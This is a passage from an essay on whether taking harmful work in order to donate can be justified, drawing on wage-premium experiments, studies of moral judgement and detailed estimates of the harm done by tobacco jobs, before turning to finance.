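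Such changes matter even to a utilitarian who doesn't value integrity for its own sake. Suppose George takes the laboratory job and after ten years no longer minds the work. He is less miserable, but he was a better choice than his rival only because he was reluctant. Once he works as eagerly as the rival would have, his research causes the loss of 50 healthy life-years a year instead of 20, and the net good of his keeping the job falls from 30 to zero.

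## How people respond when offered harmful work

George's friend could tell him that the weapons research would go ahead without him. People with real job offers usually have to guess what will happen if they refuse, but economists can run experiments in which workers know exactly. Although the sums are small, the experiments show whether people avoid harmful work because refusing does some good or because they do not want to do it themselves. Other studies examine the extra pay in harmful industries and how observers judge people who do both harm and good.

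### Pay in industries that people think immoral

Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that opera singers and dancers earned "exorbitant rewards" partly because people thought their work shameful, and that their pay would fall if opinion changed. MacAskill used a similar idea to argue that controversial careers pay more. In *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) tested this idea with Swiss wages from 2010 to 2016. They asked 177 students to rate 20 industries from very moral to very immoral. They included six industries that they expected people to disapprove of, in tobacco, weapons, gambling, banking and lending.

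Hourly wages were 14.8 per cent higher in industries whose rating was one standard deviation worse (roughly the typical distance from the average). The economists had allowed for differences in workers' age, sex, nationality, experience and managerial duties, and in the industry's size and sales. They had picked the industries before looking at wages, but worried that their choice might still have favoured their theory, so they asked research assistants who did not know the study's purpose to pick 50 industries. For those industries, the wage premium was 7.4 per cent using students' ratings and 9.1 per cent using ratings from 303 people who broadly represented German- and French-speaking Switzerland.

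These premiums matter both to critics of harmful work and to people who would take it in order to donate, because only the extra pay depends on taking the harmful job. Someone who could earn $100,000 in a harmless industry would gain between $7,400 and $14,800 a year before tax by moving to one that people rate a standard deviation worse. At $5,500 per life saved, donating the whole gain would save between one and three lives a year. In MacAskill's example, Sophie's lucrative job paid $100,000 a year more than the charity job, but most of a gap that large would have to come from something other than the work's bad reputation.

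Even the smaller premiums may have other causes. Banks may pay well because they need unusual skills or because the hours are long. The economists could not measure everything that makes a job demanding. Surveys avoid this problem by asking about jobs that differ mainly in the employer. In a survey published in 1996, Robert Frank asked students how much extra pay they would want to work for Camel cigarettes rather than the American Cancer Society. But a student who asks for a lot more may dislike the tobacco company or may like the charity.

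Executives in disreputable industries also earn more. Novak and Bilinski (2018), in *Social stigma and executive compensation*, found a premium of about $279,000 a year in tobacco, alcohol and gambling firms, or 24 per cent of average pay in their sample. For chief executives it was $388,000. The premium was largest in tobacco and smallest in alcohol, and tobacco firms paid more if their headquarters were in states that spent more per person on preventing smoking. The premium also rose in the firearms and military industries after a gunman killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007. The shooting did not make arms executives more skilled, so the rise is good evidence that public disapproval has some effect on pay.

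Novak and Bilinski explained the premium as compensation for what executives lose by working in these industries. Chief executives of tobacco, alcohol and gambling firms sat on 14 per cent fewer outside boards than other chief executives, and those in tobacco 35 per cent fewer. Executives who left these firms had 68 per cent lower odds of finding a new job within five years. Someone who plans to donate an executive's salary should therefore subtract what she may lose later. The premium also does not show that executives have moral objections to the work, because an executive who cared nothing about smokers would still want compensation for a damaged career.

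### Paid to give bad advice

Schneider and colleagues created a small labour market in a Zurich laboratory in 2017, with 240 participants, to separate moral objections from other drawbacks of a job. They first tested honesty by having each participant report a die roll to someone else. Participants earned five Swiss francs plus the number they reported (a franc was worth about a dollar), so they could gain by lying about any roll below six. If the other person believed a lie, that person earned nothing and a UNICEF fund for children with malaria lost the price of one treatment. Participants said what they would report for each possible roll. Sixty-six lied for gain. Of the other 174, 161 always told the truth.

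Participants then competed in groups of six for jobs as advisers, over 15 rounds. Each adviser recommended one of ten options to a client outside the laboratory. Nine paid the client a franc and gave the fund another treatment, while the tenth paid the client nothing and took a treatment away. The job was to recommend a good option in some groups and the bad one in others, where the recommendation form stated that the bad option would save the most children. Both jobs took the same effort, and clients followed 84 per cent of the recommendations.

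Almost everyone applied for the honest work in every round. Participants who had lied for gain applied for the dishonest work 90.6 per cent of the time, compared with 61.6 per cent for those who had not. About a fifth of those who had not lied for gain never applied for it, although they could have asked for up to 50 francs a round. Dishonest advice paid on average 2.58 francs a round more than honest advice, whose wage settled close to 2.90 francs, and the people willing to give dishonest advice gained from others' reluctance. The difference in pay grew over the 15 rounds, even though people who refused the dishonest work could see what others were earning from it.

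Brun, Schneider and Weber (2020) registered this experiment three years after running it, so readers cannot check whether the researchers planned their analysis in advance. A more basic limit is that a consequentialist could also have refused the work, because a client whose firm found no adviser got no advice and had a 90% chance of picking a good option. Groups offered dishonest work filled about 1.2 fewer jobs per round than groups offered honest work, so the refusals probably protected some of the fund's money.

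### A job that will be done anyway

In 2023 Schneider and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 354 participants, and this time published their hypotheses and planned analysis beforehand. Each group always had four jobs, and a computer filled any that people did not want, so refusing a job protected nobody. This is the central assumption of the replaceability argument.

The jobs concerned American gun policy. In the harmful version, a worker chose a false statement that played down the number of children who die from gun violence. The economists later showed this statement to Americans in a survey. The worker also moved 0.60 francs in donations from Everytown for Gun Safety to the National Rifle Association (NRA), which campaigns against gun regulation. Workers could reduce this to 0.40 francs by giving up 0.20 francs of their pay. In the beneficial version, they chose a true statement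 and moved 0.40 francs from the NRA to Everytown, and could increase this to 0.60 francs by giving up the same amount. A third version of the job had no effect on either organisation. Anyone who was not hired did a harmless task for a fixed wage.

Only 11.6 per cent of the participants thought it ethical to take money from Everytown and give it to the NRA. Suppose that a worker shares the majority's view, and thinks that a franc gained by the NRA is as bad as a franc lost by Everytown. Moving 0.60 francs then does 1.20 francs of harm, and moving 0.40 does 0.80. If she refuses the harmful job and a computer takes it, the computer will move the full 0.60, because it never pays the fee. With the computer as her replacement, the difference she makes by taking the job and paying the fee is:

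W − R = −0.80 − (−1.20) = 0.40

In the beneficial job, she would do 1.20 francs of good and the computer would do 0.80 in her place, which is also a difference of 0.40. A pure consequentialist should therefore want the two jobs equally, and should prefer the harmful one if it pays more. The same is true of someone who plans to give her earnings away outside the laboratory.

The 164 participants who had not lied for gain in a similar test of honesty applied for the harmful work 79.4 per cent of the time, compared with 96.8 per cent for the 190 who had. When they applied, they asked for 1.98 francs on average, compared with 1.13 francs for those who had lied. In the beneficial version, both groups applied over 96 per cent of the time and asked for about 0.80 francs. By the last five rounds, the harmful job paid 0.95 francs, about 1.6 times as much as the beneficial one. One participant left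 the room rather than take part in the harmful version, giving up substantial earnings despite knowing that this would not change the final donations.

Schneider and colleagues reasonably concluded that people avoided the harmful work mainly because they did not want to be involved in it, not because they wanted to reduce the harm. A participant who cared only about the two organisations' money, or who did not care about guns at all, would have found the two jobs equally attractive. The beneficial job also paid about the same as the neutral one, so participants wanted extra pay to do harm but did not accept less to do good. In this laboratory, at least, the premium came from dislike of the harmful work, which Frank's question about Camel could not establish.

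The dislike was not very strong, since even the more honest participants applied for the harmful work in about four rounds out of five. It may have come partly from concern for reputation, because each person's photograph appeared beside a record of the jobs they had done, although most participants were strangers. Habit may have mattered too. Outside the laboratory, refusing harmful work often does prevent a little harm, and people who have learned to refuse it may not work out the consequences again for an experiment.

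Schneider and colleagues had expected people hired for harmful work to behave worse once they had the job, because it attracted those with fewer scruples. Workers could pay a fee to reduce the harm of the harmful job or increase the benefit of the beneficial one. Across both jobs, workers who had lied for gain paid the fee only 16 per cent of the time, while the others paid it 40 per cent of the time. Yet workers in the harmful job paid it about 34 per cent of the time, twice as often as those in the beneficial job. Higher wages may partly explain this, because the difference fell from 17 to 10 percentage points, and was no longer statistically significant, once the economists allowed for pay. Workers in the harmful job may also have paid the fee to feel better about a job they disliked, while those in the beneficial job may have felt they had already done enough. The economists offered these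 explanations cautiously because they had not predicted the result.

These results partly support MacAskill's belief that a conscientious person in a harmful job will do less harm than her replacement. People who had not lied for gain were more than twice as likely to pay the fee to make the job less harmful. But the replacement may be less careless than MacAskill assumes, since many of the people who took the harmful job also paid. Few employees of a weapons company can reduce harm as these people could, by paying a known fee without asking a manager.

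Some evidence suggests that real industries attract people in the same way. A few days before the first experiment, participants rated how willing they were to work for 26 well-known companies and in 20 industries. Those who went on to lie for gain were more willing than the others to work in places that a separate group had rated as immoral. These were only stated preferences, but participants who did more of the dishonest work in the laboratory also tended to be more willing to work in such industries.

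### Whether reluctance is evidence of wrongness

The participants who refused the gun job may have recognised a good moral reason, or they may have made a mistake. Someone who agrees with Kutz about complicity can say they were right not to help spread a falsehood, even though a computer would have spread it without them. A consequentialist can say they avoided taking part themselves but left Everytown with less money than it could have had. Both sides can accept everything the economists measured. A larger experiment would give a more precise estimate of how many people refuse, but it would not settle this disagreement.

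Wages are an even weaker guide to whether a job is wrong, because people's beliefs about a job can affect its pay even when those beliefs are false. If Smith was right about opera singers, public disapproval once raised their pay, and hardly anyone now thinks it wrong to sing in an opera. Shared reluctance is better evidence of wrongness when people still feel it after learning the facts and hearing the arguments against their reluctance. The participants knew how the jobs worked, but nobody asked them to defend their refusals or told them that a consequentialist would have accepted.

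The findings are more useful for checking the factual claims in moral arguments. If a person's case for taking a harmful job depends on a large pay premium, on a less careful person taking the job if she doesn't, or on her own willingness to reduce the harm, evidence about wages and behaviour can strengthen or weaken that case. It can also help her predict whether she would stay in the job. But someone who thinks the work violates people's rights can accept all this evidence and still object.

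### When doing some good looks worse than doing none

People who donate from a harmful job also have to consider their reputation, since it affects how much good they can do. Daniel Pallotta's company raised more than $305 million for charities in nine years, but it was run for profit, and he earned nearly $400,000 a year. When this became public, he faced so much criticism that the company soon collapsed. He reported that donations from one annual event then fell from $71 million to $11 million.

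*Tainted Altruism* (Newman and Cain, 2014) reports four experiments on how people judge good deeds that also benefit the person doing them. In one, participants read about a man who volunteered at a woman's workplace to win her affection. Participants who read only one version rated his morality at an average of 4.75 out of 9 if she worked at a homeless shelter and 5.62 if she worked at a coffee shop, although at the coffee shop he was equally self-interested and helped nobody in need. Participants who read both versions rated his morality about the same in each, and thought he did more good at the shelter.

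In another experiment, participants imagined choosing someone to run a fundraising event. One organiser charged a flat $10,000, and the other took 5 per cent of what he raised but could raise more. Participants who imagined running a charity gave up an average of $173,470 in extra funds rather than hire the one on commission. Those who imagined raising money from investors for a company gave up only $59,090. The charity would therefore have lost far more money because of participants' dislike of his profit than it would have spent on his fee.

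Newman and Cain thought that people compare a self-interested donor with someone who gives for purely generous reasons, but do not compare an ordinary selfish person with anyone better. They tested this with a business owner who wanted more customers. Participants rated him 5.70 if he tried to attract them by giving millions to charity and 6.34 if he spent the same money on advertising, a difference just short of statistical significance. When Newman and Cain reminded participants that he could have done the other thing instead, they rated the donor higher, at 6.53 compared with 5.49 for the advertiser.

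The effect was weaker in an experiment about a real campaign, in which the clothing company Gap gave half the profits from certain products to fight disease. Participants who read that Gap kept the other half liked the company less than those who read only about the donation, and even less than those who had heard nothing about the campaign. But they did not consider Gap less moral than the group that had heard nothing did. So self-interest removed the credit for the donation, without making Gap's conduct seem worse than doing no good at all.

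Hafenbrädl (2026) explained these judgements in *Social Rewards Protection Theory*, using six experiments with 4,732 adults in the United States and Spain. He argued that people reserve trust and admiration for good deeds that require sacrifice, and regard someone who claims that trust and admiration without making the sacrifice as a kind of cheat. When people were open about what they gained, participants no longer thought worse of them. A banker who says how much of her salary she keeps may therefore attract less resentment than one who only mentions her donations.

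These experiments are a poor reason to think that self-interested giving is worse than selfishness. The judgement disappeared when people saw both cases, and reversed when they considered what the donor could otherwise have done, which is the comparison needed to judge net good. However, neither the volunteer nor the Gap campaign harmed anyone. People might think better of a tobacco executive if reminded that she could have kept her whole salary, but they might not if reminded that she could have worked elsewhere.

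### Balancing a harm with a good deed

Johnson and Ahn, in *Principles of moral accounting*, studied how people judge someone who has done both harm and good. In the first of their nine studies, participants read about harmful acts, such as dropping two pounds of litter, and rated the person from −5 for strong blame to 5 for strong praise. In some versions the person then did an equal amount of good, such as picking up two pounds of litter. Participants blamed the person much less in these versions, but still a little.

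Doing twice as much good as harm made little further difference. People who picked up four pounds of litter after dropping two received slightly less blame than those who picked up two, but on average they still got no praise. If larger donations have equally little effect, few people are likely to admire a worker whose benefits are 100 times her harms much more than one whose benefits are twice her harms. Johnson and Ahn did not test ratios close to that, so this is only a guess. Even if it is right, it would not count against the thresholds that 80,000 Hours suggests, which concern whether an act is permissible, not how much praise it earns.

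Participants also preferred good deeds that repaired the harm the person had done. They blamed a litterer less if she cleaned up the neighbourhood she had littered than if she cleaned up a different city. They blamed her slightly more still if she mowed a neighbour's lawn, but that difference was too small to be statistically reliable. This preference resembles the philosophers' argument that Hiroki cannot make up for breaking Gemma's foot by giving to UNICEF. It supports that argument only modestly, because participants were judging how much blame a person deserved and may have taken a closely matched good deed as a sign of remorse.

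Johnson and Ahn thought people were mostly judging character. In several of the studies, participants' opinions of a person's character helped explain how much they blamed that person, and they were more lenient when guilt or shame had prompted the good deed. Character is reasonable to consider when choosing a friend or colleague, but it is less relevant to whether a job is right. The participants' examples ranged from littering to fraud, and most were much milder than the harms of a dangerous industry. Johnson and Ahn doubted whether the same patterns would hold for murder.

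Participants also blamed people less when the harm came before the good than when it came after, although the total was the same. An executive who retires from a harmful industry and becomes a philanthropist may therefore get more credit than a philanthropist who later joins such an industry. Johnson and Ahn left open how people would judge someone who plans from the start to do harm and make up for it afterwards, as a person does when she takes a harmful job in order to donate.

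## The case of tobacco

A tobacco executive who took her job to donate the salary would be carrying out such a plan on a very large scale. Her net good is easier to estimate than most people's, because researchers count tobacco deaths every year and companies publish their sales and executives' pay. Yet people who have tried disagree about whether she would do more good than harm.

### Counting the deaths

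Tobacco kills more than seven million people a year, according to WHO's *Tobacco and nicotine* (2026). *Global, regional, and national prevalence of second-hand smoke and attributable disease burden* (Flor, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of deaths at eight million for 2023. Smoking itself causes 5.8 million of these deaths, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Harms of Cigarette Smoking*, and second-hand smoke causes most of the rest.

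Doctors can rarely say that smoke caused a particular heart attack, so researchers estimate what share of all heart deaths would not have happened without it. For second-hand smoke, Flor and colleagues used this formula:

share = P × (RR − 1) / (1 + P × (RR − 1))

P is the proportion of people who breathe second-hand smoke. RR, the relative risk, is how many times as likely they are to get the disease as people who don't. If a third of the population breathes second-hand smoke and this raises the risk of fatal heart disease by 30 per cent, RR is 1.3 and the formula gives 0.1 / 1.1, or about one heart death in eleven.

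Researchers usually divide tobacco deaths among companies by market share. The Examination's *How we determined the world's deadliest company* (2026) names China National Tobacco Corporation, which dominates the Chinese cigarette market and whose products probably killed more than 57 million people between 1990 and 2023. The reporters used the low estimate of China's tobacco deaths and the high estimates for other industries, so the ranking is fairly reliable. But market share measures only whose cigarettes people smoked. Many smokers would have bought another brand without the company, and most people who die from smoking this year started decades ago, when other people ran the companies.

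A quicker method, described in the magazine Nautilus, is to count one death for every million cigarettes. Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro, shipped 607.4 billion cigarettes in 2025. By this method, those cigarettes will eventually kill about 607,000 people.

### A chief executive who gives everything away

In *Aligning executive incentives with global public health goals* (*Progress in Health Sciences*, 2015), Pearce and Denkenberger compared deaths from tobacco and alcohol with the pay of the executives who sold these products. They mainly proposed that companies pay executives for reducing deaths, with rewards that rise exponentially as more lives are saved. They also observed that the tobacco executives could not make up for the deaths even by donating everything they earned, since saving a life then cost about $3,400.

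In 2016 Robert Wiblin reworked their data in 80,000 Hours' *Just how bad is being a CEO in big tobacco?* After correcting one salary, he calculated that companies with 45 per cent of the world market paid their chief executives $23 for each death. But he held an executive responsible only for the deaths that would not have happened under her replacement. One estimate, based on share prices, put a chief executive's effect on company performance at 20 per cent. Wiblin assumed that sales would be 5 to 40 per cent higher under the best candidate than under the next best. He guessed that half the extra sales would come from rival brands and half from people who would otherwise not have smoked.

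| Step | Small effect on sales | Large effect on sales |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for each death from the company's products | $23 | $23 |
| Extra sales because of the executive | 5% | 40% |
| Pay for each death from those sales | $460 | $60 |
| The same, leaving out sales taken from rivals | $920 | $120 |
| Extra deaths for a salary of $1 million | 1,090 | 8,300 |
| Healthy life-years lost, at 20 per death | 22,000 | 165,000 |

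The figure of 20 comes from WHO estimates that smokers lose ten years of healthy life on average. About half of them die of smoking, so those who do must lose about 20 years each. If the executive gave her whole million to the Against Malaria Foundation, at the $3,000 per life that Wiblin used, she would save 333 children. Each would gain about 60 years, for a total of about 20,000 healthy life-years. At best she would save roughly as many years of life as her work took from other people, and at worst her work would take eight times as many as she saved.

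Most of Wiblin's inputs still look reasonable. According to As You Sow's *Philip Morris* (2023), PMI's chief executive received $15.8 million in 2022. Dividing this by 607,000 deaths gives $26 per death, although the pay and the sales come from different years. For 2021, *Global, Regional, and National Burden of Smoking-Related Diseases* attributes 6.18 million deaths and 165 million lost healthy life-years to smoking, or 27 years per death. The figures in *The disease burden attributable to tobacco use in China and its provinces* come to 24 years per death, 21 from early death and the rest from illness. Wiblin's 20 is therefore about right for early death alone. He left out both the years of illness that smoking causes and those that mosquito nets prevent.

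The cost of saving a life has changed more. GiveWell now estimates that the Against Malaria Foundation saves a life for every $5,500 it receives. At that cost, a million dollars saves 182 children and gains 10,900 healthy life-years, about half of Wiblin's figure.

### What decides whether she does net good

A critic of Wiblin's estimate replied that a chief executive can make a company more valuable without selling more cigarettes. Tobacco companies can charge far more than cigarettes cost to make, whereas Wiblin had treated cigarettes as a commodity, which would give companies little control over the price. In 2014 the American company Altria made an operating profit of $6.9 billion on revenue of $21.9 billion. When Philip Morris once cut the price of Marlboro by a fifth, its shares fell 26 per cent in a day because investors expected lower profits. An executive can also cut production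 costs or make profits steadier, which investors value. Boards are also poor at predicting who will do best, so the person they choose may be no better at selling cigarettes than the runner-up.

The critic guessed that the harm should be halved three times, for prices, costs and boards' mistakes. The critic also doubled the benefit, because there are probably better charities than the Against Malaria Foundation for a donor who accepts some risk. Dividing Wiblin's estimate of the harm by eight gives 2,750 to 20,600 healthy life-years. The critic published a range of 1,360 to 5,500, which doesn't follow from these factors. The benefit rises to 40,000, so by these estimates the executive does more good than harm across either range.

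The halvings are guesses, and the first two probably go too far. If extra profit came equally from sales, prices and costs, a third of it would come from sales, not the quarter they imply. But the critic was right that Wiblin's method could be badly wrong about an executive who specialises in raising prices. The WHO considers taxes the most cost-effective way to reduce tobacco use, and taxes work by making cigarettes more expensive. An executive might even reduce smoking if she charged more than her replacement would have.

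Most of the dispute is about one quantity, the percentage that the executive adds to the deaths from her company's products. If she donates all her pay, harm and benefit are equal when this percentage is:

(60 × $23) / (20 × $5,500) = 1.25 per cent

Here 60 is the number of healthy life-years gained per child saved, 20 is the number lost per smoking death, $23 is her pay per death, and $5,500 is the cost of saving a child. Her salary does not appear, because a larger company would pay her more and kill more people. Wiblin's assumptions imply that she adds 2.5 to 20 per cent, and the critic's imply 0.3 to 2.5 per cent. Nobody has measured the true figure, and an executive could hardly know her own, so she cannot be confident that her total is positive.

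The argument about better charities is weaker, because the executive could give to them from any job. Neither Wiblin nor the critic allowed for what she could earn elsewhere. If a harmless company would pay her $800,000, only $200,000 of her donations would depend on her working in tobacco. That pay gap is roughly in line with the premium that Novak and Bilinski found in disreputable industries.

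| Assumptions | Healthy life-years lost | Healthy life-years gained |
|---|---|---|
| Wiblin's | 22,000 to 165,000 | 20,000 |
| Wiblin's, at $5,500 per life saved | 22,000 to 165,000 | 10,900 |
| The critic's | 2,750 to 20,600 | 40,000 |
| The critic's, at $5,500 per life saved, halved for a better charity | 2,750 to 20,600 | 21,800 |
| The same, counting only the extra $200,000 | 2,750 to 20,600 | 4,400 |

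So even someone who accepts all the critic's adjustments to the harm estimate should usually prefer the harmless job. The tobacco job does more good only near the bottom of the estimated range, where the executive has almost no effect on how many people smoke.

### An ordinary employee

Pearce (2021), in *Tobacco killed 500,000 Americans in 2020*, compared the American tobacco industry's 480,000 deaths a year with its 124,342 jobs, which comes to about 3.9 deaths per job. If each death takes away 20 healthy life-years, an average employee's share of the harm is 77 life-years a year. If $5,000 saves a child who gains 60 healthy life-years, one life-year costs about $83. The employee could then save as many life-years as her share by donating about $6,400 a year.

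Newer figures raise this estimate a little. The U.S. Surgeon General's *Eliminating Tobacco-Related Disease and Death* puts the toll at more than 490,000 deaths a year. With that number and a cost of $5,500 per life saved, the matching donation is about $7,200. If each death means a loss of 27 healthy life-years instead of 20, it is nearly $10,000.

The number of jobs is less certain. Pearce's article *Towards Quantifiable Metrics Warranting Industry-Wide Corporate Death Penalties* cites official categories for tobacco factories, wholesalers and shops. But Michigan Tech's *Jobs versus Death Toll* (2019), which describes the same research, calls farmers the industry's largest group of workers. If the count leaves farmers out, each worker's share of the deaths is smaller than calculated.

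An average share also doesn't measure the difference that one worker makes, because the industry can replace most workers who resign. Pearce recognised a similar problem with companies. He wanted courts to dissolve the whole industry because closing only a few companies would lead the others to produce more.

Even with these corrections, many people will find the price absurdly small. Pearce imagined a firm called Lazy Assassins Inc., whose 120,000 professional killers each kill one person every three months. Its workforce and death toll are almost the same as the tobacco industry's. Pearce used the example to argue for closing companies that kill more people than they employ, but it also illustrates this objection. If each victim loses 20 healthy life-years, an assassin could match the harm by giving about $7,300 a year to malaria charities. Hardly anyone would say that this made the job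 acceptable, or even morally neutral.

The price is low because many poor children still lack cheap protection against malaria, not because the arithmetic is wrong. A consequentialist can add that the low price should trouble people in harmless jobs as well. If a teacher could spare $7,200 a year but keeps it, the loss of life that money could have prevented equals an average tobacco worker's share of the harm. That is a serious challenge to the teacher, but it does not excuse the assassin, whose victims have a right not to be killed. The example is a good reason to doubt that a job becomes permissible as soon as its net harm reaches zero.

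The amount an employee would have to donate depends much more on how far benefits must exceed harms than on the cost of saving a life. If benefits must be two to five times the harms, as 80,000 Hours suggests for some side effects, she would have to donate between $14,000 and $36,000 a year. Under its ratio of 100 to 1 for serious violations of moral rules, she would have to donate $720,000 a year, far more than an ordinary salary.

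The price of saving a life would also rise if many of her colleagues did the same. If all 124,342 of them did, they would give about $900 million a year, more than twice what GiveWell directed in the year covered by its latest metrics report, and the cheapest opportunities to save lives would soon run out.

### What smokers agree to

Unlike an assassin's victims, smokers make a choice when they buy cigarettes. Wiblin left open whether selling cigarettes to people who know and accept the risk is worse than letting people die whom a donation could easily have saved. The critic objected that Wiblin's estimate gave no value to the pleasure of smoking. The critic suggested that donors who give cash to poor families because they trust them to know what they need should extend the same trust to smokers.

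This objection is fair for some smokers. A man who takes up cigars at 50, knows the risks and enjoys every cigar has a better claim to have consented than most customers. An estimate that counts his lost years but not his enjoyment exaggerates his loss. But people consent only if they know what they are agreeing to and can refuse, and cigarette smokers often meet neither condition.

Addiction makes tobacco hard to refuse. WHO reports that over 60 per cent of smokers in the countries surveyed intend to quit. Such intentions may be weak, so this alone does not show that they smoke against their will. But counselling and medication can more than double a person's chance of quitting, which is hard to explain if most of those who fail simply prefer to smoke. Only 31 countries offer comprehensive help of this kind and publicly fund all or part of its cost.

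Many smokers also started young, and a 15-year-old who tries a cigarette is not agreeing to 40 years of addiction. WHO warns that nicotine is especially harmful to children, adolescents and young adults, whose brains are still developing, and that early use can make long-term dependence more likely. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids says that tobacco companies, in their own documents, described young people, often teenagers, as "replacement smokers" for customers who die or quit. The US Department of Health and Human Services has projected that 5.6 million Americans who were then under 18 would die early from smoking if rates did not fall.

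The companies also lied. In 1994 the heads of the largest companies told Congress that they believed nicotine was not addictive. In 2006 a US judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the companies had known it was addictive, publicly denied it and suppressed research showing it. She also found that they had controlled nicotine levels to create and sustain addiction. People who started smoking in those years did not give informed consent, and many of them are dying now. Deception is a weaker objection to sales today in countries where every packet carries a large picture of diseased lungs, but 38 per cent of the world's population lives in countries whose warnings fall short of WHO's standard.

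Some of the people tobacco kills never bought a cigarette. Flor and colleagues estimate that second-hand smoke killed 1.66 million people in 2023, about a fifth of all tobacco deaths, including 59,000 children and adolescents. Even if we ignored every smoker's death on the grounds that smokers consent, on Wiblin's assumptions the executive would still take between 4,400 and 33,000 healthy life-years from other people, compared with the 10,900 her donations would now gain. In the United States, consent would excuse more of the harm, since second-hand smoke causes only about 4 per cent of the deaths in the Surgeon General's estimate.

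The tobacco industry harms many people who have not properly consented, so the more lenient thresholds for consensual harm don't apply to it as a whole. An executive who donated everything would reach a ratio of 100 to 1 only if she added no more than one death for every 8,000 her company's products already cause.

### Marketing and bookkeeping

Employees contribute to these deaths in very different ways. According to WHO, advertising and promotion recruit new tobacco users and discourage existing ones from quitting. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids says that smokers lose at least ten years of life compared with people who never smoke. If a marketing manager's campaigns create 100 lifelong smokers a year, those smokers lose about 1,000 healthy life-years in total. If the next applicant would have created only 80, her taking the job causes the loss of an extra 200 life-years, and she would have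 to donate about $18,000 a year to save as many. If she opens a market that the company would otherwise have ignored, she is responsible for all 1,000 and would have to donate about $92,000 a year.

If a tobacco company's bookkeeper quit, his replacement would probably do the same work. The bookkeeper does harm mainly because one more willing worker lets the industry grow slightly. If he adds a fifth of a job to the industry, and that job does average harm, other people lose about 16 years of healthy life for each year he works. A donation of $1,400 would save about as many. This estimate of the harm is probably too high, because the average includes marketing jobs, which do more harm than bookkeeping.

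The two jobs also differ in what the worker has to want. The marketing manager doesn't need anyone to die, and would be glad if her customers lived long and kept buying, so in that sense the deaths are a side effect. But for her campaign to succeed, she needs customers to keep smoking, including those who are trying to stop. Quinn asks whether the worker deliberately involves the victims for her own purposes. The manager does, and this counts heavily against her. It would count against her even if she recruited fewer smokers than her replacement would, although she would then have a much better defence.

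The bookkeeper at most enables what she does, and he would have the same plans at a company that sold soap. This is true only while he keeps honest books. If he disguises payments for suppressing research, he takes part in the deception. An honest bookkeeper who gives away a few thousand dollars a year can make a reasonable case for his job, as long as he has looked for work elsewhere. Accountants can work in almost any industry, so he may well find it.

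### Work on less harmful nicotine products

Tobacco companies also offer scientists the chance to develop safer replacements for cigarettes. PMI says it wants a smoke-free future. It sells e-cigarettes, tobacco that is heated without being burned, and nicotine pouches that people place between the gum and the lip. Tobacco Reporter's *PMI Reports $40B in Revenue, Including 42% from Smoke-Free Products* says about 43 million adults used these products in 2025.

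Suppose that Lena, a chemist, develops a pouch that 1,000 people use because of her work. Let s be the share of them who would otherwise have smoked all their lives, and h the harm of the pouch as a fraction of the harm of smoking. The people who would have smoked avoid 1 − h of the ten years that smoking costs, and the rest lose h of ten years. Lena's total is therefore:

1,000 × 10 × [s(1 − h) − (1 − s)h] = 10,000 × (s − h)

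She does good if s, the share of users who would otherwise have smoked, is larger than h, the pouch's harm as a fraction of smoking's. If the pouch is a fifth as harmful as smoking and half its users would have smoked, she saves 3,000 healthy life-years. If only a tenth would have smoked, her work causes a loss of 1,000. The formula leaves out users who later move on to cigarettes, and counting them would make the result worse.

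Nobody has a reliable value for h. Tobacco Tactics' *Philip Morris International*, from a research group that monitors the industry, calls the clinical evidence on the safety of heated tobacco inadequate and at risk of bias. WHO says heated tobacco gives off toxic emissions similar to those in cigarette smoke and does not help smokers stop using tobacco. The second point does not settle whether switching helps, because a product could be less harmful without ending anyone's addiction.

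PMI's sales offer some evidence about s. In 2025 it shipped about nine billion fewer cigarettes (a fall of 1.5 per cent) and 20 billion more smoke-free units (a rise of 12.8 per cent), so its total shipments rose. If each additional smoke-free unit had replaced one PMI cigarette, the company's cigarette shipments should have fallen by about twice as much. But some buyers may have switched from other companies' cigarettes, and one company's shipments cannot show how many buyers had never smoked. Worldwide, the number of tobacco users fell from 1.38 billion in 2000 to 1.2 billion in 2024, according to PAHO's *WHO tobacco trends report* (2025), but WHO credits governments' efforts for the decline.

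PMI is not giving up cigarettes quickly. Marlboro's share of the cigarette market reached a record in the last quarter of 2025. Edwards and Hoek (2026), in *PMI's 2025 results for cigarette shipments debunk 'smoke-free world' rhetoric*, argue that the year's results cast doubt on the company's stated commitment. Smoke-free products supplied 41.5 per cent of PMI's revenue in 2025. They supplied just over 40 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to El Plural's *Philip Morris supera los 11.400 millones en ingresos* (2026).

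Another worry is that some of the new customers may be young people who would never have smoked, each of whom reduces s. WHO says that nicotine pouches appeal strongly to young people, and PAHO's *WHO urges governments to protect young people from addiction to tobacco* (2026) describes the industry's tactics for attracting them as increasingly sophisticated. Andrew Black, who heads the secretariat of WHO's tobacco treaty, expresses the same concern about young people in UICC's *Tobacco use remains a major cancer risk as nicotine products evolve* (2026).

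Lena can reduce h in the laboratory, but her colleagues in marketing largely decide s. The pouch could save lives if they sold it only to middle-aged smokers, but promoting it to students could cause deaths. Before accepting, she should find out whether she would have any say in how the pouch is marketed, and whether the company opposes the taxes and advertising bans that would move people away from cigarettes faster. If she would have no say, she could use much the same skills to develop medicines that help smokers quit, where nobody would profit from recruiting teenagers.

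## The case of finance

An estimate of the harm done by a tobacco job can start with a count of deaths. The harm of a finance job is harder to estimate, because most of the harm critics blame on finance is lost money, and the losers range from billionaires to families who lose their homes. Critics also don't object to most of the people who work in the sector, so someone considering a job there needs to know which complaints apply to that particular job.

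### What critics object to

The most common complaint is that fund managers charge for a service that is worth nothing to their clients. An active manager picks shares to try to beat the market, while an index fund buys a slice of every large company. Active investors as a group own much the same shares as the index funds, so their average return must be about the same before fees and lower after them. If $100,000 grows by 6 per cent a year before fees, after 30 years the saver has about $558,000 in a fund that charges 0.1 per cent a year and $432,000 in one that charges 1 per cent. Active managers may still benefit the public, because their research can make share prices more accurate and so direct money to the companies that will use it best. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Warren Buffett, who looks for undervalued firms and often buys after a crash, when other people are selling.

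Banks can also take risks at other people's expense. A bank that borrows heavily to make loans keeps the profits in good years, but if enough loans fail, taxpayers may have to rescue it and people who never dealt with it may lose their jobs. These losses are externalities in the strict sense, since the victims never agreed to the risk. In 2013, 80,000 Hours' *Show me the harm* cited a calculation in the sector's defence. If finance raises economic growth by 0.1 percentage points a year, the extra output over twenty years adds up to about 21 per cent of a year's GDP, enough to pay for a crisis that costs 15 per cent. The arithmetic is right, but a case for having banks does not justify every risk they take.

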